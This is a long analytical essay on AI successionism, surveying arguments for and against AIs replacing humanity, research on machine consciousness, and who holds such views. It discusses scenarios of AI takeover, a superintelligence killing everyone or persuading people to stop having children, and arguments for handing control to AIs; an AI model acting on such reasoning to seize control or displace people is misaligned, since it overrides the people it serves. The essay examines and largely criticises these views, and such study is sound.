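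Nobody can rule this out. But if humans cannot recognise Z, they also cannot tell a machine that has it from one that doesn't, so Z cannot help them decide which machine should inherit the future. Erik Hoel's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* goes further and takes as a basic moral principle that a future has worth for us only if we find it recognisable. He asks what murder would mean to a digital mind that can copy itself without limit. His principle seems too strong, since modern life has value even though a medieval farmer would have found much of it unrecognisable. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that people should not give up their own future for a good they could not detect.

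The snail comparison also supports less than Faggella wants. Snails didn't have to die out for musicians and mathematicians to exist. Greater abilities don't usually give one being a claim to what belongs to another, either. A brilliant composer may have richer experiences than her neighbour, but that doesn't entitle her to his house.

AIs might collectively matter more than humans even if no single AI matters more than a person. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review essay that Schwitzgebel co-wrote, examines three recent books on the moral standing of animals and machines, and finds principles in them that could make the combined interests of insects or AIs outweigh those of humanity. The essay mainly defends the conditional claim that if certain principles are right, humans deserve a much lower priority than they now get. A reader can accept that result or take it as a sign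 that one of the principles is wrong. Shiller similarly says that sceptics may treat his paper as a reductio, an argument whose unacceptable conclusion shows that one of its assumptions is false.

### What happens when value has a formula

Some successionists say the universe should have more of a single quantity, such as complexity or intelligence. Laine objects that maximising any precisely defined quantity of this kind gives absurd results.

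Take complexity. The standard mathematical measure is Kolmogorov complexity:

K(x) = the length of the shortest computer program that prints x

A universe that maximised complexity in this sense would be noise. A million coin tosses have about as much complexity as a string of that length can have, because there is usually no shorter way to describe them than to list them, whereas a short program can print a million zeros, so their complexity is very low. Nearly all strings are about as hard to shorten as the coin tosses. There are 2^n strings of *n* binary digits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that short. Shuffling the letters of *Hamlet* would almost certainly raise its complexity, because it would destroy the patterns that make English fairly predictable.

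Entropy is no better as a goal, since maximising it would leave only thin, even gas or black holes. Maximising negentropy, or order, which some people propose instead, would leave a motionless universe at absolute zero. Laine suspects that "intelligence" seems safer only because nobody has defined it precisely. Sutton's preferred definition, the ability to achieve goals, supports this suspicion, since an agent could be superb at achieving goals and care only about counting grains of sand.

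A defender might reasonably say that only the right kind of complexity matters, but then some other judgement decides which kind is right, and complexity is no longer the measure of value. Happiness is a more serious candidate. Maximising it would presumably mean filling the universe with copies of the smallest possible device that can feel bliss, and some utilitarians would accept that. Most people would think that a world without friendship or knowledge had lost something, however pleasant it felt.

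This objection mostly doesn't apply to Shiller. He doesn't reduce wellbeing to one quantity, and he agrees that filling the Earth with identical happy creatures would lose something of value. He also doesn't need a formula to say that a life without dementia is usually better than a life with it. But the less his artificial creatures' lives resemble ours, the harder it is to say how much better off they are, and his principle applies only if they are much better off.

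It is less clear whether potentia escapes this objection. Faggella could say that it is an open-ended range of powers, not a quantity to maximise. On a sympathetic reading, he wants life to become more varied while individuals keep their place in it. But nothing in the idea of power protects individuals, and a ruthless conqueror may have more of it than all its victims combined. Faggella also requires consciousness, which suggests that even he doesn't think potentia is enough. He then has to say how much of one he would give up for the other.

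Laine tests the theory against Faggella's essay "Muses, Not Sirens", which considers AI partners for men. Faggella favours partners that would spur men to concentrate and work harder. Most people who have been in love would say that he leaves out the main part of it, though one essay doesn't refute a theory of value.

Neither successionists nor humanists have a formula for value, but successionists need one more, because they propose giving control of the world to whichever minds it ranks highest.

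### Mind children

The family metaphor in Moravec's *Mind Children* can also serve as an argument. Every generation gives way to another with different values, and hardly anyone calls this a catastrophe. If AIs are our children too, perhaps we should feel the same about giving way to them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Scientific American* in 1994 that robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children".

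The economist Robin Hanson has developed this furthest. In "Most AI Fear Is Future Fear" (2023), he argues that much of what people fear from AI would probably happen without it. Given enough time, our biological descendants would also develop strange values and displace people like us. AIs descend from humanity too, since people design them and train them on human culture. Hanson thinks anyone who can accept very different biological descendants should be able to accept very different artificial ones.

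This argument is a good challenge to people who want today's human values to last forever. Someone who feels no closer to the humans of the year 12000 than to a machine civilisation has little reason to prefer the humans. But the argument shows at most that AIs would be no worse as successors. Someone who prefers AIs must also believe, as Shiller does, that their lives would be better.

Descent is also a weak basis for kinship when it only means that people created something. A virus made in a weapons laboratory descends from human minds in that sense. Children inherit much more. A daughter may reject her parents' religion and politics, but she gets hungry, lonely and bored much as they did, and nobody needs to test whether a newborn can feel pain. A language model learns from what people have written, which may or may not give it anything like the feelings that led them to write.

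The pace of change matters too. Human generations overlap for decades, so the old can teach the young and argue with them about what to keep. Hanson could fairly reply that a terrible change is no better if it happens slowly, but a slow change at least gives people a chance to notice that something is going wrong.

Hanson's argument from descent works best for the minds in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain, with that person's memories and personality, so it inherits far more than a chatbot does. In a blog reply also titled *The Age of Em*, fellow economist Bryan Caplan objected that Hanson tacitly assumes ems are just as human as we are. Caplan's evidence is that Hanson writes so little about the biological humans who would be living at the same time. This evidence is indirect, but the assumption matters a great deal, because an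 em that feels nothing would preserve a person's memories without anyone experiencing them.

### Could the successor have no experience at all?

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed in 2024 that people might prepare AI successors in case a pandemic or runaway climate change made human extinction unavoidable. They considered successors that might carry on human psychology without being conscious. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Erler agrees that the idea is coherent. If beliefs, memories and desires are only patterns of information processing, an unconscious machine could have them, and it might even count as the same person. But he doubts that such a successor would be worth much.

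Erler asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, becoming extraordinarily good at chess or finishing a great novel without ever being aware of it. He then imagines a world of systems like AlphaZero that keep improving in science and culture, with no conscious observer anywhere. Few people would choose the sleepwalker's life, and it is hard to see why a world of such systems would be better. He concludes that the case for successors is much stronger if they are conscious. He also thinks a rogue superintelligence is unlikely to be a good successor, because its makers would have designed it as a tool.

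Lavazza and Vilaça replied in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024) that trying to prevent extinction seems compatible with their approach, since human life is full of value. Their proposal is therefore much weaker than Shiller's. They want successors if humanity is doomed, whereas he thinks humanity should make way for successors even if it isn't doomed.

Some people deny that a being must have experiences to matter. Pumo's *In the infinite game there is no win condition* sketches an ethics based on agency, in which beings that pursue goals could matter without feeling anything. The text includes a warning that it is extremely speculative and more confident than it should be. The view has some appeal, because people care about things they will never experience, such as what happens to their children after they die. But the people who care about these things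 are conscious, and it is not obvious that the goals of a thermostat, or of a far more intelligent system that also feels nothing, could matter in the same way.

So the argument depends a good deal on whether AI can be conscious. That is difficult to test, because scientists still disagree about what produces consciousness in the human brain. In 2025 *Nature* published a study that tested two leading theories on 256 people. Supporters of each theory had committed in advance to predictions about brain activity, and the results contradicted important predictions of both.

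Asking a language model whether it has experiences is not much help, because it has learnt from countless human descriptions of experience. Researchers have tried to get round this by looking inside the models. In October 2025, Cameron Berg and colleagues reported that one model claimed to have experiences more often when they suppressed its internal features linked to deception and role-play. Developers train many models to deny being conscious, so the change may have weakened that training rather than revealed something the model was hiding.

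The same month, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a more controlled experiment. He inserted the pattern for a particular concept into a model's internal activity, then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is evidence that a model can sometimes report on its own internal states, which earlier sceptics had doubted. As Lindsey acknowledged, the experiment doesn't show that being in those states feels like anything.

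In January 2026, Shiller and several colleagues published the first results from a "Digital Consciousness Model", which combines evidence under many competing theories of consciousness. They found that the evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively. The evidence against ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was much stronger. The answer depends on how much weight each theory deserves, so the model is more useful for showing where the disagreements are than for resolving them.

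The neuroscientist Anil Seth is more doubtful about machine consciousness in general. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He considers conscious AI unlikely on the current path of development, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. If he is right, an AI could be more intelligent than all of humanity without being conscious.

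Sceptics of machine consciousness, such as Seth, sometimes appeal to autopoiesis in the original biological sense of a system that builds and maintains itself, not in Faggella's sense. Schwitzgebel replies in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* that he doesn't see why consciousness should require this, and that engineers could design a standard AI system to have it anyway. His example makes it harder to rule out machine consciousness on these grounds, but it gives no reason to think such a system would feel anything.

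None of this evidence settles whether the successors in Shiller's argument would be conscious, because he is talking about machines that people might build decades from now. His argument also requires these machines to have good lives, and a conscious machine might be miserable. There is even less evidence about what would make an artificial mind happy than about whether it could have feelings at all.

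A successionist who is unsure whether AIs would be conscious may still favour replacing humanity. Suppose she thinks a future of conscious AIs would be worth ten times as much as a human one, and a future of unconscious AIs worth nothing. If she cares only about expected value, she will favour replacement if the chance of consciousness is above one in ten. If she thinks the conscious future would be worth a million times as much, a chance just above one in a million is enough. Almost no evidence about consciousness could then change her mind, and she has no way of measuring how much more the conscious future would be worth.

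## The argument for a future that stays human

Many humanists would refuse to be replaced even if they were certain that the machines would be conscious and happy. They give four main reasons: people are entitled to favour their own kind, nothing has value except to somebody, the things people love have no substitutes, and nobody may replace people without their agreement. Each reason has weaknesses, but a successionist who refutes one still has to answer the others.

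### Favouring one's own kind

Nina Panickssery objects to successionism because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her relatives to strangers with the same qualities. She would not have her family sterilised or killed so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she thinks most people feel the same way. She does not claim that human lives are worth more than other lives, and she concedes that it would be hard to justify a theory of value that required flesh and blood.

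Philosophers call this kind of reason agent-relative because it belongs to a particular person. Each father, for example, has a reason to rescue his own child first. Panickssery can therefore agree with Shiller that artificial creatures might have better lives than ours and still refuse to be replaced by them.

She says that biology hardwired this preference into her, which is a weak defence. One reader replied that he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it. A better defence is that most people still approve of loving their families after thinking about it, whereas few approve of hurting their opponents.

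Partiality is harder to defend for a species than for a family. People love their relatives after years of living with them, but nobody has met the humans of the year 3000. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024) that anyone who distrusts AIs because their values might differ from hers has some reason to distrust other humans too. Partiality could also favour the machines, since some people may one day love an AI more than they love most humans. The reader who suppresses his urge to hurt opponents also said that before accepting a successor he would want to meet it and see whether it delighted him as a child at play does.

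Panickssery makes an exception for very gradual change, in which each generation gives rise to the next and approves of it, and nobody is replaced at any particular moment. She doesn't object to our descent from apes, which she contrasts with a story in which chimpanzees farm llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

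She has tested this exception on stranger cases. If a computer ran her family and their descendants at enormous speed, she might accept whoever emerged at the end, as long as everyone in between had really lived. She values her children for themselves, not as a step towards grandchildren. She is unsure about editing herself, one gene at a time, into her own distant descendant, but leans towards yes if she could reflect on each step. She does not think any of this resembles how companies build AI.

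The exception allows more than it seems to. Suppose each generation keeps 99% of whatever makes its parents recognisably human. After 500 generations, or about 12,500 years, less than 1% would remain, even though nobody had objected to any step. Panickssery therefore objects to how humanity is replaced, not to its eventual disappearance. Approval at each step may also mean little if AI tutors brought up the people who give it.

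### Value to whom?

In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel calls for a new humanism and argues that value is always value to someone. If so, the claim that a future of AIs would be better is incomplete unless we specify for whom. It might be better for the AIs, but it would hardly be better for the people they replaced.

The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar argument in "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He thought there was no cosmic point of view, so human beings could be neither important nor unimportant from it. In his view, people who call humanity a speck in a vast universe make the same mistake as people who once put humanity at its centre.

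This argument is a good reply to Sutton, who asks people to take the universe's side. But it gives humans no priority over a conscious AI, which would also be someone whose future mattered to it. The argument is much more useful before anyone builds such minds, because nobody yet exists who would lose that future.

The idea that all value depends on a valuer also has a well-known difficulty. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth destroying every plant and animal around him before he dies. Most people think this would be wrong, even though no human would be left to mind. Samuel's side can answer that the animals would mind, and that people alive today care what happens to forests after they themselves die.

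But if people can value things that will exist after their deaths, successionists can value a galaxy full of digital minds. Samuel's argument shows that this is their own preference, no more binding on other people than anyone else's, but it can't show that they are mistaken to want it.

### Things that have no substitute

Laine uses the parable of the plastic forest to argue more broadly that nobody can say exactly what is good about love or happiness. If someone listed their good qualities and a machine intensified each one, she could not be sure that the list was complete. He expects the objection that people would keep choosing the intensified version, which would prove that they preferred it. He answers that repeated choice doesn't prove this, because someone force-fed enough fentanyl would also keep choosing fentanyl.

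His readers' objection that forests can be improved is stronger than it appears, because the forests that Americans love are already replacements. Loggers have cut about 96% of the old-growth redwoods on the West Coast, and less than 1% of the original forest survives in the East, where a fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut. Someone who regrets those losses might be delighted if a new technology suddenly brought the old forests back. So sudden replacement is not always bad, and people can sometimes recognise an improvement without a complete list of what makes forests good.

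The objection is weaker against a different claim, that love attaches to a thing itself and not just to its qualities. A couple who scattered their son's ashes in a small, scruffy wood wouldn't accept a finer wood as a substitute, though they might want someone to clear the litter and plant more oaks. Similarly, a man who wants his friend to recover from an illness doesn't want to replace him with a healthier friend.

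The philosopher Samuel Scheffler observes that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last. Someone who values human friendship, jokes and singing will want *those* to continue, even if machines could produce something equally good.

This argument applies most clearly to people now alive, and to the languages, religions and customs that people have inherited and hope to pass on. It applies less to humans who will be born in a thousand years, whom nobody yet knows or loves. A successionist willing to wait until everyone alive today had died naturally would not take away anyone's friends, but would still end the traditions those friends had cared about.

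### Who gets to decide

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that if he weren't involved in AI, he would ask, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" This is the argument from consent. Succession would permanently affect everyone, no country has voted for it, and most people would presumably refuse. A small group has no right to impose it on them, even if it is right that the machines would be wonderful, just as a surgeon needs a patient's permission even for an operation that will certainly help.

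Often nobody admits to having decided to hand control to AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who told her that he did not prefer permanent rule by a benevolent AI but saw no alternative. He sounded to her as though someone else had already made the decision. One unnamed employee, whom she met within weeks of moving to San Francisco, is weak evidence about an industry. But if each developer believes that the others have already decided, they can all help bring about an outcome that none of them would have chosen.

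Consent is also an issue for people who hope to merge with machines. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* asks who would own the computers that ran uploaded minds, and predicts that rich people would keep everyone else out. That is a guess, and many technologies that began as luxuries became cheap. Ownership is the more serious worry, because a person who existed only as software on a company's computers would depend on that company to stay alive.

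It is less obvious how much agreement would be enough. If everyone had to agree, one person could block any new technology, and societies adopted electricity without a worldwide vote. A bare majority seems too little, because 51% of people should not be able to vote the other 49% out of existence. It seems reasonable to require more agreement when a loss is more personal and harder to reverse. Nobody should die for the sake of a successor without personally agreeing to it. Broad public support could be enough for handing over parts of government, as long as people could later reverse the decision.

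Control succession, by definition, rules out that last condition. Those who agreed to it would give up their descendants' power to choose as well as their own. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can freely sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abandon it. If Mill is right, it is even harder to see how one generation could give up freedom on behalf of all later ones.

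A successionist can reply that humanists make choices for other people too. If they hold AI back, some people will die of diseases that it might have cured, and those patients never agreed to wait. This harm is real and may be very large. But a society can reverse a decision to wait, unlike a decision to give up control for good. The patients also have a stronger claim to better medicine than to having AI take control, and better medicine may not require that.

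Some people would settle for what humanity *would* agree to if it were wiser. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, an idea he called "coherent extrapolated volition". One of Panickssery's readers suggested that, after such reflection, most people might consider it child abuse to have a child without enhancing it. That would worry anyone who wanted ordinary children. Hypothetical agreement is also not the same as actual agreement. A doctor may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the patient would have agreed with a doctor's training.

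### Three views of extinction

If everybody freely decided to stop having children, nobody could complain about a lack of consent. One of the main disagreements in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) is whether anything would still be wrong. The paper separates the process of *going* extinct from the state of *being* extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it makes people suffer or die early. Torres identifies three positions on whether anything else about extinction is bad.

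On **equivalence views**, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. On **further-loss views**, the absence of humanity afterwards is also bad. On **pro-extinctionist views**, that absence is an improvement, because it ends human misery or the damage people do to other species. Most pro-extinctionists still condemn killing anyone to bring about extinction.

Torres applies these positions to several ways a superintelligence might cause our extinction. In one, it attacks with drones and engineered diseases. In another, it persuades everyone that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over about 120 years.

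| Position | AI kills everyone | AI persuades everyone to stop having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad, if the persuasion is honest |
| Further-loss | Terrible, and the lost future may be the worst part | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | Terrible while it happens, but the world is better afterwards | Good |

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic further-loss argument. He thought the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because the surviving 1% could rebuild. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people would still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years with a steady population and 100-year lifespans.

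Torres mostly favours the equivalence view but would still go to great lengths to prevent an AI catastrophe. People have trouble imagining eight billion deaths, and the victims might suffer in a way that victims of other disasters do not, because they couldn't tell one another that it isn't the end of the world.

Some further-loss views, which humanists might expect to support their case, could lead to successionism. If extinction is bad because it would deprive the universe of happiness or knowledge, machines might provide more of both. Whether replacement by AI counts as extinction also depends on how "humanity" is defined. Torres notes that Nick Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include an AI that had killed every member of our species. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions,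 use "human" to include non-biological descendants with comparable moral status. Under such definitions, someone could promise to prevent human extinction without insisting that our species survive.

A humanist can rely more on Scheffler's view. Torres counts it as a further-loss view, but the losses it describes are human activities that people already value, and a machine could only replace them with activities of its own.

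Torres also thinks the word "successionism" understates the problem. Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people in Silicon Valley reject successionism but still want posthumans to replace our species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. The warning is useful because either plan could leave the world without ordinary humans. But calling both plans pro-extinctionist hides a difference between them, because a woman who uploads her own mind has chosen for herself and wrongs other people only if they have to follow her.

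### A religious version

Religious humanists have another reason for rejecting a contest between people and machines. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), whose title means "magnificent humanity", is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. An encyclical is one of the most authoritative letters a pope can write. Leo signed this one on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which defended workers' rights during the industrial revolution. The date suggests he sees AI as a comparable upheaval.

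The doctrine of human dignity is much older than either letter. An earlier Vatican document on AI, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), explains that people have worth because God created them in his image, whatever their skills or achievements. A machine much cleverer than a person would therefore have no better claim to the future, just as a professor has no better claim to life than someone with dementia. Most secular humanists also believe that people have equal worth, but they find it harder to explain why.

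This reason persuades only people who share the belief. It is also a clearer reason to protect each person than to protect the species. The Catholic Church honours celibacy and expects the world to end one day, so it cannot regard the end of human history as the worst possible outcome. But it leaves the timing to God, and a believer would have no reason to think that God had authorised an AI company to bring that end about.

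### Is this just prejudice?

Successionists reply that partiality towards humans is a form of bigotry, as Page did when he called Musk a speciesist. Racists also call their preference for their own kind natural. On this view, ignoring a conscious machine's pain would be as arbitrary as ignoring someone's pain because of her skin colour.

That is a fair criticism of anyone who would ignore a digital mind's suffering. But someone can give that suffering full weight without agreeing to give the digital mind the world. A father does nothing wrong by buying his daughter a bicycle that another child would have enjoyed more, though he would do wrong by stealing it from that child. The worst racists enslaved people and seized their land, which is much more like stealing the bicycle than buying it.

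This distinction doesn't clear humanists completely. Segregationists often said they only wanted to keep their own schools and neighbourhoods, but keeping them was unjust because they already had the best ones. If humans owned everything and digital minds owned nothing, keeping what we have would be open to the same objection.

Critics can also turn the analogy against successionists. Williams imagined powerful, well-meaning aliens whose plans for a better world had no place for human life as we know it. He compared the people who resisted them to a small human group defending its identity against a larger one that wants to absorb it. If a richer and happier population offered to take over Greenland while its current population of about 57,000 died out, hardly anyone would call the Greenlanders racist for refusing. A proposal to replace all Chinese people with robots would horrify nearly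 everyone. Including everyone else in the proposal would make it less discriminatory, but it is hard to see how that would make it better.

It also matters whether the machines exist yet. Deciding not to build a mind is unlike turning away a refugee, because there is nobody yet who needs help. Once conscious machines exist, they will have claims of their own, and "we were here first" will be a much weaker answer. The comparison with racism is therefore a good argument for treating digital minds well and for not reserving the whole universe for humans, but it doesn't show that humans have to let machines replace them.

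### Sharing the future

Some philosophers hope that humans and digital minds can both have a future, under rules that protect each from the other. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examine this possibility in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021). They think some digital minds might get far more wellbeing than a human could from the same resources, because they could run faster, need less to survive or feel more intense pleasure. A strict utilitarian might then want to give all resources to those minds.

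Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to these digital minds, or 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. The third is 99.99% as good as the second for a utilitarian who cares about total wellbeing. They suggest it might also be more than 90% as good as the first from an ordinary human point of view, because an economy run by digital minds could be so much richer than ours. Even 0.01% of the Sun's output is more than 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

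One of Panickssery's readers proposed dividing the universe by distance instead. People with ordinary values would get everything within a billion light years, and people with grander plans would get the rest. If the reachable universe extends about 16 billion light years, the first group would get roughly one part in 4,000 of its volume, still far more than they could easily use. But another reader replied that ordinary people may not want to risk everything they care about for a small chance of somebody else's utopia.

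Some disagreements are also hard to settle by dividing up space. A person who thinks factory farming is monstrous will not accept it in one galaxy because everyone in the next is vegan. Cruelty to digital minds would raise the same problem, so rules for sharing space would have to limit what each side could do inside its own territory.

Political power is harder to share than energy. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could copy themselves very quickly. If every copy had a vote, a candidate could win by making more voters. Denying votes to all digital minds would leave them at the mercy of humans, so a fair system might have to restrict copying or make each new mind share its maker's vote.

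Carlsmith is more concerned with the attitude behind such rules. He thinks people who fear that AIs will ignore everyone else's values should be careful not to ignore others' values themselves. He wants them to respect boundaries and leave room for beings who want different things. But he also warns that treating another kind of mind gently does not make it safe. His example is Timothy Treadwell, who lived among Alaskan grizzly bears, loved them and was killed by one in 2003.

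Rules would not protect humans for long if much more powerful AIs were not inclined to follow them. The United States broke many of its treaties with Native American nations once it was strong enough to do so. Humans could also lose their share of land and energy without anyone breaking a rule, if machines outbid them year after year. Coexistence would therefore require limits on what humans could sell, and AIs that would reliably follow the rules even when no one could force them to. Building such AIs is a large part of the alignment problem, which people would have to solve before giving up the power to enforce the rules themselves.

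## Who holds successionist views and how many do

Only a few well-known people have said publicly that they would accept AI replacing humanity. Others may agree privately, but nobody knows how many. The most commonly repeated figure, 5 to 10% of AI developers, probably comes from one researcher's estimates. Even a reliable count would not measure successionists' power, since most who have spoken openly do not run AI companies.

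### People who say so themselves

The best evidence that someone is a successionist is their own public statement. Everyone in this table has made one, though they differ widely in what they accept.

| Who | What they accept | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Sutton, AI researcher | Control succession, and possibly human extinction | For extinction, that humans were holding the universe back |
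| Hans Moravec, roboticist | Control and experiential succession | That the machines carry on as humanity's "children" |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber, AI researcher | Control succession | None stated beyond growing complexity |
| Guillaume Verdon, founder of e/acc | Control succession; less clear on experiential | None stated beyond greater intelligence |
| Daniel Faggella, entrepreneur | Control succession, with no guarantee that humans survive | Consciousness and the capacity to keep developing |
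| Derek Shiller, philosopher | Experiential succession, perhaps with a few token humans | Much better lives than ours, and no force |
| Matthew Adelstein, philosopher | Control succession | That the AIs reflect well on moral questions |
| Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize | A share of control for AIs, even unaligned ones | That the AIs matter morally about as much as humans |
| Michael Druggan, formerly of xAI | Succession even at some danger to himself and his family | That the AI matters vastly more than humans |

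Sutton has been unusually frank about human extinction. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes him imagining that AIs take over and kill everyone. He then asks whether it is "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers attacking successionism, quotes him saying in another answer that human extinction "would be OK" if people really were keeping the universe from being the best it could be. Both remarks are about hypothetical cases, and he doesn't call for AIs to kill anyone in either. Because they are Sutton's own words, they are better evidence of his views than Musk's account of what Page once told Musk is of Page's.

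Schmidhuber, whose research group invented a type of neural network later used for speech recognition on phones, told the *Guardian* in 2017 that people should see humanity as a small stepping stone towards greater complexity and be content with that.

Some of the others are harder to classify. AI Frontiers quotes Verdon as saying that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe should not stay "perpetually anchored to the human form", but a transhumanist who hopes to upload her own mind could say the same.

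Barnett is more of a borderline case. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he writes that unaligned AIs, meaning those that do not share human goals, would probably be conscious and have about as much moral value as humans, partly because developers will train them on human data. Yet in *The standard case for delaying AI* he says that human extinction would be a terrible outcome for the people alive when it happened. He would let unaligned AIs have some say over the future, but he would not accept their killing everyone.

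Critics of successionism sometimes group successionists with people who have made much weaker claims. AI Frontiers mentions Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, who wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. As the commentary acknowledges, Davidson was comparing AI control with rule by a single human, so he could still prefer democracy to either.

The investor Peter Thiel is another doubtful case. According to Fortune (2025), he struggled to answer when an interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. He eventually said yes, then talked about transforming human bodies and minds, which is transhumanism. Two weeks later Musk said that a human economy would one day look as quaint as cavemen throwing sticks into a fire, and wondered what purpose people would serve once machines did all the work. He was making a forecast that people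 who dread such a future also make.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, have both used the e/acc label, but that alone doesn't make them successionists. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), Andreessen lists Verdon's pseudonym among the movement's patron saints but writes that people will always be the masters of technology. Tan does not seem to have said whether he would accept AI replacing humanity.

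### The "Worthy Successor" symposia

In 2025 Faggella held a symposium called "Worthy Successor" in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. About 100 people came, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025), which summarises a report in *Wired*. Faggella also held a symposium in New York that year.

Kylie Robison reported in *Wired* that Faggella had advertised guests from all the top Western AI laboratories. He had a reason to make the guest list sound impressive, but it would not be surprising if some laboratory employees came to a Sunday afternoon party in San Francisco about the future of AI.

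Not everyone there was eager for machines to take over. One speaker, the philosopher Michael Edward Johnson, raised a concern that a humanist could share. He warned that building AI without understanding consciousness was risky, because people might enslave something that could suffer or trust something that couldn't.

Sigal Samuel's *Vox* article of 28 May 2026 opens with a guest at an invitation-only "Worthy Successor" symposium who openly disagreed with its premise. The article quotes Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who now campaigns for AI regulation, telling the symposium that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Samuel notes that this would be normal to say in most circles. It stood out at an event devoted to creating something that would not remain a tool.

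Carson's presence is a good reason not to count guests as believers. Some people go to such events to argue, to meet potential employers or to gather material for an article, and outsiders cannot easily check the guest list of a private party. Even if half of the 100 guests in San Francisco worked at leading laboratories and all of that half were convinced successionists, they would be only 50 people in companies that employ many thousands between them. The symposia show that successionism has an organiser and an audience, but they do not show what share of the industry agrees.

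### A niche view with influential believers

The best-known press account is David A. Price's *Wall Street Journal* essay of October 2025. Price coined the name "Cheerful Apocalyptics" for people in AI who are untroubled by the prospect that machines might push humanity aside. He described their position as niche but said it had influential believers.

Asked how common successionist views were, Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, said that AI researchers often talked this way at dinners and parties. Some of them, he said, thought people with children were too attached to the human species to be trusted on the subject. But he thought only a small number of people actually believed it, although they were in very influential positions.

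Both observations can be true, because people can talk constantly about an idea that few of them accept. Lanier has worked in the industry for decades, so his impression deserves some weight, but he dislikes successionism and did not name the influential people he had in mind.

Other outlets made the view sound more alarming when they retold Price's essay. Landymore's article is titled *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, but in it Landymore writes more cautiously that some industry figures are "pretty okay with" machines subjugating, replacing or wiping out humanity. The headline greatly exaggerates what Price found, since being okay with something is not the same as hoping for it, and Sutton, at least, is open about his opinion.

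Truthdig quotes a paper calling such sentiments "alarmingly common" among leaders in AI. This is hard to reconcile with Price's term "niche", unless "common" means only that several prominent people have said such things. If five of the fifty best-known people in AI were successionists, writers could reasonably call that either alarming or niche.

### Where the figure of 5 to 10% comes from

People arguing about successionism online often say that 5 to 10% of AI developers would find it acceptable for AI to replace humanity. The figure was circulating by early 2024, usually without a source, and very probably came from Andrew Critch.

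AI Frontiers attributes two separate estimates to him. He estimated that about 5% of AI professionals believe AI will be fitter to survive than humans, and that humanity should embrace this and go extinct, as most species eventually do. He estimated that about 10% are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior and the universe will be better if it replaces us entirely. Somebody may have combined these two estimates into a single range.

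If so, the range of 5 to 10% is a mistake, because the two estimates describe people who accept extinction for different reasons. On Critch's figures, the share who accept it for either reason should be between 10%, if everyone in the smaller group also belongs to the larger one, and 15%, if the groups don't overlap.

Critch's estimates are not survey results. The commentary gives no sample, question or date for them, and does not explain how he arrived at them. Presumably he was generalising from people he had talked to. Even if he had asked 100 AI professionals chosen at random and ten had agreed, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 5% to 17%. And he would not have met them at random. Critch is known for worrying about extinction, so people with strong opinions about it are more likely to seek him out, and he is more likely to remember a colleague who welcomed the end of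 humanity than one who showed little interest in the subject.

It is also unclear who counts as an AI professional. The term could mean a few thousand people at the leading laboratories or several hundred thousand engineers worldwide, most of whom have probably never thought about the question.

The AI Frontiers commentary stretches the estimates further in two ways. It treats the 10% as utilitarian successionists, who want as much happiness in the universe as possible. But someone who isn't a utilitarian might think AI will be morally superior because it will be more honest or less violent than people. It also uses the figure to suggest that utilitarian thinking is more common among AI leadership, although Critch was estimating the views of professionals in general.

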